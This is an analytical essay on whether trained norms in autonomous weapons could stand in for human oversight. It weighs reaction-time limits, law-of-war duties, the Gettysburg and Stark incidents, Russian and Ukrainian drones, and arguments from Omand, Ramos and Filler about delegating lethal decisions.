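# Can internalised norms replace human oversight when autonomous weapons must decide in seconds?

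## What does it mean for internalised norms to replace human oversight?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Warships have carried such weapons for decades to defend against missiles. The best known is the American Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that, according to the U.S. Navy, can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a missile or a fast aircraft by itself. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes it as a last defence for when a threat is seconds from impact and people would react too slowly. In those seconds the system has to distinguish a hostile aircraft from a harmless one, with no time for anyone to review its decision.

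One response is that restraint in combat, meaning holding back from wrong or unlawful force, never depended on review. A soldier with a second to decide whether to shoot cannot consult a supervisor, and relies on norms that training has made automatic. If that is good enough for the soldier, the argument goes, a weapon with internalised norms could also do without a supervisor.

Human crews also get this decision wrong. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to defend an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. Its crew fired two missiles at American fighter jets returning to the carrier, mistaking them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), one jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, the second missile narrowly missed its target, and the cruiser's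 crew targeted a third jet but did not fire. The equipment meant to identify the jets as friendly was not working, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know this. Earlier that year, CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* had reported that crews in those waters often had only seconds to decide whether to engage. Because people decided to fire, the episode gives some idea of how human judgement performs in conditions where an autonomous weapon might replace it.

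### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons sort them by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, choosing it and firing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines the United States' own terms, which match the loop terms only roughly.

| Human role | What the person does | Closest US term |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack before it happens | Semi-autonomous |
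| On the loop | Watches while the weapon acts by itself, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon and takes no part in the attacks that follow | Autonomous |

Under the US definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A homing missile launched at a chosen ship qualifies, even though it steers itself. So does a weapon sent against a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. One human choice can therefore cover several attacks, and it can be unclear which ones. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the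 original approval allows the drones to hunt them one by one.

Sources also disagree about supervised weapons. The Department of Defense counts them as a kind of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) distinguishes them from autonomous weapons, and an encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), calls them semi-autonomous. The Department's usage is better here because a supervised weapon, which has a human on the loop, goes ahead with an attack if the person does nothing, while a weapon with a human in the loop does not.

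The same weapon can also fall into different categories depending on its orders. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive, cited by Just Security, says the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Governments also differ on which weapons count as autonomous. Diplomats in the UN talks on these weapons have provisionally settled on a description close to the American one, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Britain has used a much stricter definition. Enemark told a parliamentary committee, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, that the British definition reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which would exclude weapons that already choose their own targets.

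### What the law of war protects

*Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, confirms that the law of war covers AI as it does every other means of fighting. Four of the law's duties matter most for a weapon that chooses targets.

Distinction, which ethicists often call discrimination, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be unlawful. The law also forbids attacking fighters who have surrendered or who are too wounded or sick to fight. Commanders may not order that there be no survivors, which is the old ban on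 declaring "no quarter".

These duties are much harder to meet for some targets than for others. A missile in flight has no civilian use and cannot surrender. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such "military objectives by nature" with a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. A weapon acting on outdated information could attack the bus after it has returned to civilian use and kill its passengers. For weapons aimed at people, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation without a significant risk of violations, including against people who are wounded or surrendering. Current use is mostly against the easier targets. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where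 there are no civilians and often under human supervision, but the ICRC sees those limits loosening.

The jets over the Red Sea were military aircraft, so shooting at them was a blunder but did not breach the principle of distinction. Shooting at an airliner on the same approach, with the same mistaken label, could have breached it.

### Norms in soldiers and norms in machines

An internalised norm is a standard of conduct that an agent follows from its own trained disposition, without anyone instructing or checking it at the time. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint sees a man come round a corner with something in his hand, and holds fire when the man raises his arms. The soldier does this without asking permission or consulting the instruction card in his pocket. A procedure, by contrast, is an external rule, order, checklist or approval step that governs the use of force. Examples include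 the card, a radio call to a superior, and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force.

Norms and procedures often have the same content, and armies drill procedures so that they become habits. An internalised norm differs in that it still guides conduct when no one is giving orders or checking compliance. It can also guide conduct beyond what any procedure requires. Enemark points to soldiers who spared an enemy the rules allowed them to kill, and to others who disobeyed orders for the sake of a greater good.

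It is hard to tell from the outside whether an internalised norm or an external check led to a decision. The Gettysburg's crew targeted a third jet but held fire. Trained reluctance, a checklist or a late correction on a screen could each produce that result.

An "internalised norm" in a machine could mean at least three things. The simplest is a coded constraint, a condition that engineers write into the software to block attacks outside a set area, after a set time, or on anything that displays a red cross. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, has such limits on time and area. Engineers can read a coded constraint and predict its effect, but it covers only what they thought of, and it relies on a physical sign to stand in for the moral fact. Enemark objects that a sensor may detect an object the size and shape of a rifle without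 any judgement of who is carrying it or why.

Designers could instead give the system explicit numerical weights for expected civilian harm and military advantage, and have it compare the totals before each attack. Enemark doubts that a human life and a military objective can be measured on a common scale. A defender might reply that commanders already make this trade-off without writing down the figures, and that written figures would at least give lawyers something to dispute.

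The remaining possibility is a learned disposition. Developers show a system many examples, or reward some of its choices and penalise others, until it usually acts with restraint. No single line of code contains the rule. This is the closest of the three to how an army trains a recruit, and the disposition may carry over to situations that no engineer listed. It is also the hardest to verify, because developers have to infer the norm largely from how the system behaves in tests.

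Only a learned disposition strictly fits the definition of an internalised norm. A coded constraint is closer to an external procedure built into the machine. It may be an excellent safeguard, but an argument based on the trained character of soldiers does not support it.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

The case for trusting such a weapon combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that, under time pressure, trained norms restrain people more than procedure does. The second is that a weapon could therefore be trusted in the same way.

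The claim about soldiers and the claim about machines could each be true without the other. Internalised norms might account for nearly all the restraint that soldiers show, while no known training method instils anything comparable in a weapon. Or a weapon might prove dependable in exhaustive tests even if soldiers turned out to have relied on procedure. Combat records and studies of military training bear on the claim about soldiers, but only evidence about machines can settle the claim about machines.

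The Gettysburg case offers mixed evidence for the claim about people. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that key crew members failed to carry out steps that would have prevented the firing, so procedure still mattered in a very short engagement. But the official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also cites as a cause a lack of "forceful backup", the habit of speaking up loudly when a shipmate is about to make a mistake. That habit is much closer to a norm than to a procedure.

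The inference from trained soldiers to trained machines is weak because an army that trusts a recruit's training also relies on much that the training did not supply. The recruit grew up among people, knows what fear and surrender look like, and dreads a court martial. Armies also have long experience of how such people behave and where they tend to fail. None of this applies to a machine, so its makers would have to show by other means that it will reliably follow its norms.

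Mistakes also spread differently. A bad habit is usually confined to one sailor, whereas a software fault affects every system that runs the software. After the shootdown, the Navy found that the problem with identifying friendly aircraft extended beyond cruisers; an officer described it as "across the board". That fault was in identification equipment, not norms, but a flawed norm would be installed across a fleet in the same way.

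Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the claim about machines, at least for the present, during a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that he conceded autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but said the most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Someone could accept everything military writers report about soldiers' norms and still agree with him.

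### What a substitute has to supply

Oversight is the human power to check, stop or correct a use of force before, during or after it. It catches errors, brings judgement to cases nobody foresaw, can stop an attack, and leaves someone answerable. To replace oversight, an internalised norm must do all of these things, or its advocates must show that the weapon's task does not require those it does not do.

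The fair comparison is between internalised norms and oversight as people actually perform it, and on the night of the shootdown they performed it badly. But Enemark cautions that if the human record is the only benchmark, a decline in human conduct would excuse a decline in the machine's.

Catching errors takes a second check, preferably with information that was missing from the first. The Gettysburg's crew had a chance to catch the error but didn't. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised their over-reliance on information from the ship's technology. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The problem is harder for a norm inside a weapon, because the norm governs how the weapon acts on the information it has, and over the Red Sea that information was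 wrong. A perfectly restrained weapon that classed the jet as an incoming missile would have fired. To catch the error, it would have needed either an independent source of information or a norm of holding fire when identification is in doubt, along with a way to detect that doubt. Such a norm is risky in missile defence, since a ship that holds fire on a real missile may be lost.

Advocates might plausibly show that human judgement is not needed for unforeseen cases by narrowing the weapon's task until such cases become rare. A gun that fires only at very fast objects closing on a warship in open sea will encounter fewer morally difficult situations than a drone over a town. But even a weapon with a narrow task can encounter unforeseen cases. The Harpy attacks only radars, but Enemark notes that it is apparently not designed to switch itself off if people unexpectedly come close to a radar.

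The power to stop an attack matters because someone outside the engagement may know what those inside it do not. Over the Red Sea, a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but according to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both of its missiles within about a minute. For Enemark, meaningful human control includes the chance to override a machine in time. It requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for it to count as their decision. Good judgement before the first shot is therefore not enough to replace human oversight, because the weapon would also have to break off by itself when new information arrives, or respond to an outside command fast enough to matter.

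Internalised norms have least to offer on answerability. The Navy's investigators held the Gettysburg's captain responsible, even though his equipment and his team had both failed him, and the Navy relieved him of command the following month. Nobody can meaningfully punish a weapon. *Warfare* sets out the legal worry that a machine has no guilty mind, so criminal law cannot deter it. It also gives the usual reply, that a person chose to activate the weapon and can answer for that choice. For Enemark, the blame must be fair. A commander who could neither understand what the weapon was doing nor intervene would be a scapegoat, and the real source of the wrong would go uncorrected. However well a weapon follows its norms, people would still have to decide in advance who answers for it, and give that person enough knowledge and power to deserve the blame.

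## Which lethal decisions leave no time for human review?

For a defender, simple arithmetic gives the time available for human review. Divide the distance at which the defender first detects a threat by the speed at which the threat is closing, then subtract the time the defending weapon needs to aim, fire and reach its target:

review time = (detection range ÷ closing speed) − time to aim and intercept

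If the result is negative, nobody can approve the shot in time, however well trained they are. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) treats these quantities as a single budget. A low-flying missile shortens the detection range, a slow combat system delays the launch, and a slow interceptor then meets the missile so close that its debris can still hit the ship.

### How much time there is

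The curve of the earth limits how far away a ship's radar can detect a missile skimming the sea. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* (2026) calculates that a radar 30 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from 31.8 km away. With the radar at 20 metres, the same formula gives about 28 km. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a U.S. Navy training text, puts the slower anti-ship missiles at Mach 0.9, or about 300 metres per second, and the faster ones above Mach 2. RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a Soviet design, the SS-N-27, that finishes its flight at Mach 3, or about 1,000 metres per second.

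The defending weapon uses up part of that time. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) reports that Rapier, then Britain's main air defence system, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Suppose a ship's system is as fast, its interceptor averages 700 metres per second, and the captain wants to destroy the incoming missile at least 5 km away. The interceptor needs another seven seconds to fly that far, and the time the missile would take to cover its last 5 km is also unavailable for review.

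A rocket-propelled grenade is slower but is fired from much closer. According to U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command's *Soviet RPG-7 Antitank Grenade Launcher* (1976), the grenade leaves the launcher at 117 metres per second. After about 11 metres, its rocket motor ignites and accelerates it to a maximum of 294 metres per second. The table assumes a shot from 50 metres.

The last case is an attack rather than a defence. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. The table assumes these drones fly at 100 to 200 km/h.

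| Case | Distance | Speed | Time to impact | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 28 km | 300 m/s | 93 s | About 60 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 28 km | 1,000 m/s | 28 s | About 10 s |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 50 m | 117–294 m/s | 0.2–0.4 s | None |
| Attack drone on its final run | 500 m | 28–56 m/s | 9–18 s | 9–18 s, if the operator still has a link |

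Someone waiting for a light to flash needs about a quarter of a second to press a button. A driver surprised by a hazard usually takes a second or more to brake. Identifying a radar contact can take far longer. War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning* reconstructs an Iraqi fighter's 1987 attack on the American frigate USS Stark. The Stark had received the fighter's track from another American ship more than an hour before the jet fired. When the Stark's radar operator asked to warn the pilot, the officer responsible for the ship's defence told him to wait, and the team then missed the jet's turn towards them. The first missile hit two minutes after launch.

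A minute is therefore enough for an alert crew to approve or veto a shot, but probably not to make sense of confusing information, as the Gettysburg's crew also found. In ten seconds a person can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows. The grenade arrives before a person can react, and may arrive before a machine can too. Kempinski and Murphy's *Technical Challenges of the U.S. Army's Ground Combat Vehicle Program* (2012) estimates that a defensive system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop an RPG-7 only if the attacker fires from at least 30 to 100 metres away, depending on the grenade's speed.

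Even where there is time for human review, the delay makes defence harder. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) warns that some cruise missiles leave a ship time to launch only one interceptor. Against a slower missile, a captain could fire, see whether the interceptor hit, and fire again if it missed, but every second spent on approval reduces the chance of that second shot.

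But navies can gain time by buying different equipment, so some of the shortage results from their own choices. The National Academies also called for an elevated detection platform and weapons that reach over the horizon. By the formula above, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same sea-skimming missile from about 235 km, giving 13 minutes' warning of the subsonic missile and almost four of the supersonic one. However, it is difficult to pick out a small missile against the sea at that range, and the aircraft has to be in position when the attack comes.

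Some weapons attack without human approval because there is too little time to get it. Others do so because their radio link may fail, or because the side using them wants to act faster than its enemy.

### When the attacker sets the pace

According to SIPRI, the Phalanx gun checks whether an object on its radar is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust. None of these checks establishes that the object is hostile. They work reasonably well because, in open sea, few things except missiles fly fast and straight at a warship. Guns of this kind rarely carry equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, and that equipment can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not reply to its signal could be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

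The newer version described in the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones. These targets are slower and easier to confuse with civilian traffic, and the design keeps a person in the loop for them.

Patriot and Iron Dome defend much larger areas. Patriot, an American system, shoots at crewed aircraft as well as missiles. Israel's Iron Dome mainly intercepts rockets, and it predicts where each one will land to decide whether to intercept it. The rockets are unambiguous targets, but they fly over towns and through airspace that airliners may also use. According to SIPRI, such systems can run with a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on how close and serious the threat is. Crews reduce the danger by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

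Vehicle protection systems leave people the least time. They detect an incoming rocket or missile and fire at it just before it hits. SIPRI found 17 models, all designed to complete the whole sequence, from detection to firing, without human authorisation. They target munitions, but they operate on roads and in streets, where the main danger comes from the interceptor's own blast and fragments. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) notes that crews might have to switch the system off near their own infantry or among civilians. Israel's Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, though that was one short campaign. The U.S. Army has since turned to Trophy for its Abrams tanks, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army relies on radar, counter-fire, and signal processing for active protection*.

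Cheap drones have created demand for similar defences against slower targets. In July 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* presents it as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field, but a gun that aims automatically may still leave the decision to fire to a person. The drones Bullfrog targets carry no crew, but friendly drones may be nearby, and on land, bullets that miss could hit people or property.

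### When the radio link fails

Jamming can prevent human review even when there is time for it. The Harpy, an anti-radar weapon in service since the early 1990s, may have plenty of time as it circles, but its operators cannot count on a connection over enemy territory to approve an attack. Radars are among the easier targets to identify because they transmit signals, though people may be close by.

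Russia's V2U, a small drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg, has a much harder task. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes it searching up to 60 km behind the front for tanks, artillery, rocket launchers and air defences that match images in its memory. Civilians live and drive in those areas. Ukraine's military intelligence says the drone can search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

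Physical evidence of drones operating without human control in flight has become stronger. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have had some control. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. A drone with no such link either chooses its own target in flight or attacks one that someone chose before launch.

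CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones selected their targets autonomously. But the attack came before the versions without modems appeared, so an operator may have been involved. If the drones did circle first, a person had time to review the attack but may have had no way to reach the drones.

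Most AI-assisted drones in the war leave more decisions to a human operator. Russia's cheap Molniya drone needs an operator to lock on to a target. Its camera software then follows a moving, high-contrast shape to impact, even if jamming cuts the link. The software does not classify its target, so it could not recognise an ambulance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* finds that drones with machine learning generally still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

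In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, operators chose targets on their screens as small quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that if the drones lost the signal, they could use onboard vision to correct their course and prioritise targets. Parked military aircraft are easy to distinguish from civilian objects, and an airbase usually has fewer civilians nearby than a road behind the front.

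A lost link makes human review impossible, but it does not force the weapon to attack. Designers could have the weapon abort when it loses the link, though an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer. Or they could guide it through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, but CSIS points out that the cable adds weight and reduces range and payload. Militaries that choose autonomy here are avoiding those drawbacks.

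### When speed is a choice

An attacker may also leave people out of the decision because it wants to act before its enemy can respond. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he complained that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Companies offer AI on similar grounds, such as Scale AI, which promises a "decision advantage at every echelon of command", according to Just Security.

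This can make military sense. A truck that launches a missile and drives away may be in view for only a few minutes, and if it escapes it can fire again. But the attacker is weighing a lost opportunity against the risk of a mistake, whereas the crew of a ship with a missile 28 seconds away is trying to stay alive.

An attacker can also run short of time for review by taking on too many targets at once, even if none of them is approaching anyone. Mother Jones reports that Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Even 200,000 would average about 250 a day. The figure counts detections, not attacks, but at that volume a commander who wants careful review needs more reviewers or fewer targets.

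### How far speed justifies delegation

The case for delegation is strongest in defence against munitions. The attack determines how much time there is to respond, people may die if nobody fires in time, and destroying a missile does not in itself kill anyone. But these systems can still make mistakes. Kempinski and Murphy recall that the radar of the Sergeant York, an American air defence gun, once classified a ventilation fan in a test-range latrine as a potential threat. On a battlefield, such an error could kill people nearby. Even so, it is easier to build a filter that identifies fast objects on a collision course than one that identifies people who are lawful targets.

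The argument that there is no time for human review is weakest for planned attacks on people. No threat is approaching the attacker, who can usually wait, look again or call off the attack. Even a defensive gun aimed at people often has time. SIPRI describes sentry guns that Israel has used along the Gaza border and that South Korea developed for possible use near North Korea. If such a gun detects someone a kilometre away running towards it at 5 metres per second, a supervisor has more than three minutes to decide. A gunman who opens fire at close range leaves far less time, and the comparison with a soldier's trained reaction fits this situation best. But if the gun is guarding only itself, waiting for approval risks only the gun.

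Crewed aircraft come between these extremes. RF Essentials calculates that a radar 30 metres up can detect an aircraft flying at 100 metres from 63.8 km away. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft would take more than four minutes to arrive, which leaves time for a radio call and a second opinion. An aircraft flying higher would usually give more warning. Mistakes also matter more, since the aircraft has people in it and may be friendly or civilian. Crews using Patriot and the Aegis naval combat system have shot down such aircraft by mistake. SIPRI reports that Aegis's fully automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, a limit that roughly fits these warning times. The limit carries a risk, as the attack on the Stark showed, because a crew that waits for an aircraft to fire may then have two minutes to stop a missile.

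With drone swarms, the problem is the number of targets. A drone detected 3 km away and flying at 30 metres per second arrives in 100 seconds. If twenty arrive together, one supervisor has five seconds to review each, minus the time the defending weapon needs to engage them. The supervisor could approve the whole group at once, which is reasonable if every object in it is plainly an attacking drone. But over a city or a crowded front line, a single approval could also cover drones that are friendly or belong to a news crew or a rescue service.

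Mixed civilian and military traffic leaves less time to decide and makes targets harder to identify. Ousborne describes the waters near a hostile coast, where airliners and merchant ships fill the radar picture while clutter and the short distance to shore cut the warning time. Stricter identification rules help protect civilians but also take time. Whitely, in a scenario also written for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a naval force whose rules of engagement are so restrictive that they "effectively" collapse the space it has to defend itself. Using a gun in automatic mode is therefore easier to justify in mid-ocean than in a strait beneath an airline route, even against an identical missile.

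## What do military writers and defence officials argue?

In 2014, Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission on drones whose members included retired senior Royal Air Force officers, ethicists and engineers. They concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to fight on the ground within the Geneva Conventions, because the weapons would have to tell civilians from combatants and judge proportionality. In June 2026, in remarks he adapted for Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, Omand said that advances in AI had changed his mind.

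### Omand's case for delegation

His new argument runs roughly as follows:

- Hypersonic missiles, jamming and drone swarms leave too little time for a person to approve each shot, so people are moving from in the loop to on the loop.
- Russia and China have already fielded weapons that kill without human approval, and a treaty banning such weapons is not a realistic prospect.
- European governments cannot in good conscience send their forces to fight such enemies without comparable weapons.
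- Developers should be able to train AI to apply the moral constraints in the law of war.
- European governments should therefore build weapons that apply those constraints at machine speed, and make a human commander responsible for the settings.

Omand does not think that machines can be moral agents in any deep sense. He wants commanders to decide in advance, using explicit weights, how a weapon trades military effect against civilian harm.

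The argument depends heavily on the claim about training, but Omand offers little evidence for it. He points to large advances in generative AI, AI agents and AI that writes complex code. Writing code is a different task from recognising through smoke that a man is trying to surrender, and Omand cites no test in which a weapon has done that.

He also illustrates urgency and moral difficulty with separate examples. To show that time is short, he imagines a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz with seconds to respond to a drone swarm, but shooting down drones at sea raises few moral questions. To show that ethical understanding matters, he imagines an autonomous system in a crowded city, where an attacker can usually wait. Only a few cases, such as a gunman firing from a crowd, demand both speed and moral reasoning.

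Omand's point about rivals has some support in Russia's case, since Ukraine has intercepted Russian V2U drones that had no communication link, but Omand gives no example for China. An enemy's drone swarm is a reason to build fast defences against drones, which is different from building a drone that hunts people. Competition may also make the moral constraints harder to achieve. Filler warns in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a U.S. defence studies centre, that pressure to keep up leads militaries to field systems before they understand the systems' limits. A government that builds these weapons because its rivals have them will be tempted to cut short the testing that Omand's plan needs.

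Omand also argues that autonomous weapons have an advantage in accountability, because a weapon could log every setting and calculation, whereas investigators struggle to reconstruct what a soldier was thinking during three seconds under fire. Filler agrees that logs help, but he distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for that result. He also doubts that anyone can fully encode proportionality, arguing that software can estimate the blast damage to a religious building but cannot weigh what its loss would mean to people.

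Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants autonomy mainly because his country is short of people. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, he aims to get drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually through full drone autonomy. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and frontline units have only 50–60% of their authorised strength. But remote control also protects operators. Ukraine's armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. The danger to operators therefore justifies autonomy only where communication links fail or where there are too few people to control the drones. Fedorov's reasons would apply equally to a weapon with no internalised norms.

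David Deptula, of the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, makes the more ambitious claim in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* that such weapons can improve the ethical use of force, and that a ban would therefore be counterproductive. But he is describing weapons used by experienced operators who know the law of war well, so his claim gives little support to a weapon whose own norms replace the operator's.

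### Ramos's case for human judgement on the ground

Ray Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about ground combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khost in August 2009, when his platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet.

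Ramos argues that close combat on the ground is chaotic and full of deception, so soldiers must infer people's intentions from context and behaviour. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He believes that AI compares images with learned patterns but does not judge, and that it should therefore inform the decision to kill but not make it. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, so he and Omand disagree mainly about land combat.

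Ramos's own story can be read as evidence against his argument. He had air support, good communications, elite soldiers and years of military doctrine to draw on, and his trained judgement still failed. He also concedes that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, so a machine might have done better than he did.

But the story also supports his caution. All his sources agreed, so a weapon acting on the same reports would probably have fired too. As on the Gettysburg, the people firing had bad information, and better norms alone would not have corrected it. Ramos also told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his, and a weapon cannot take responsibility in that way.

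The episode best supports using a machine that can object but cannot fire. A false alarm would have delayed Ramos, which can be dangerous with an enemy approaching, but a correct objection would have spared two men. Letting the machine shoot would not have added to that benefit. The case is also of little use for judging missile defence, because Ramos had time to hear from several teams before he gave the order, and probably had time for another question, while a ship's crew may have ten seconds in all.

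Ramos claims more broadly that more data and computing power will never close the gap. He supports this by describing how AI works, but that does not establish how often it makes mistakes. A soldier who sees a figure in a window holding something long is also judging partly from appearance. Tests are needed to show whether the soldier or the machine judges better, because one firefight cannot establish an error rate for either.

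### The analogy with mission command

Armies already let soldiers kill without asking permission each time. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. If a platoon loses contact with headquarters, its leader is supposed to keep acting on the commander's intent. Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that a commander who trusts a lieutenant this way could also trust a machine, while remaining responsible for what it does.

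Filler finds a version of this view in the United States and several allied militaries. On this view, a commander controls a weapon if it behaves as the commander intended, even if nobody can interrupt each action. A commander who authorises a weapon to attack certain kinds of target within set limits delegates the execution but remains responsible. Filler compares this to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The Navy still relieves her of command, because her job included building a crew that could act responsibly without constant supervision.

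*How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article in The Blaze, makes a more detailed proposal to extend existing air defence orders to autonomous weapons. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The proposal would allow the two looser orders against warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, if there was little civilian traffic. In central Tehran, it would require "weapons hold", with a person authorising each attack.

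Commanders already use these orders to adjust how freely a unit may fire in different surroundings. But the orders work only if the unit can identify what it sees. "Weapons tight" does not prevent a mistaken attack when a crew or a machine confidently misidentifies a target. Under "weapons free", a unit could fire on any neutral merchant ship that nobody had identified as friendly, unless other rules protected it. The Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route in peacetime, so many such ships could be at risk there.

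The analogy also leaves out much of the captain's basis for trusting her officers while she sleeps. She and her officers trained in the same system, so she can predict how they will interpret an order. She has watched them work and knows who stays calm and who needs help. They also fear punishment, which cannot deter a weapon. A weapon may have completed thousands of simulated engagements, but it does not share the background that makes a brief order clear to another officer. Its commander can study its record, though a software update may make that record a poor guide to how it will behave.

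Testing could replace some of this trust. Filler argues that commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. A second opinion article in The Cipher Brief, about human review at machine speed, calls for realistic trials and deliberate attempts to make systems fail. It says that such evidence does not yet exist for most of the autonomous systems militaries are fielding or considering. If it did, a commander could trust the weapon as one trusts a well-tested missile. That might be good enough, but the trust would rest on test results and not on the comparison with a lieutenant.

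Mission command is most useful when the plan no longer fits the situation. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to stop an enemy column at a bridge, and refugees arrive instead. She knows why she is there, so she lets them cross and reports that the column has gone another way. By contrast, a weapon that attacks any vehicle of a certain type in a certain area for the next hour is following detailed orders. A weapon that interpreted its commander's intent would be more like the lieutenant, but much harder to predict.

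Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the U.S. Army War College Press, avoids the analogy's main weakness by focusing on the people involved. He urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout the process of attacking a target, rather than fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. The weapon would then need less judgement of its own, if the people who set its task had enough information to set it well.

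### Actions that can be undone

The Cipher Brief article on machine-speed review also argues that the amount of human checking should depend on what a mistake would do. A reviewer who repeats all the work loses the speed that justified using the machine, while one who glances at the result may catch obvious errors but cannot verify the reasoning. The article therefore calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions, contained from uncontained effects, and narrow from broad consequences.

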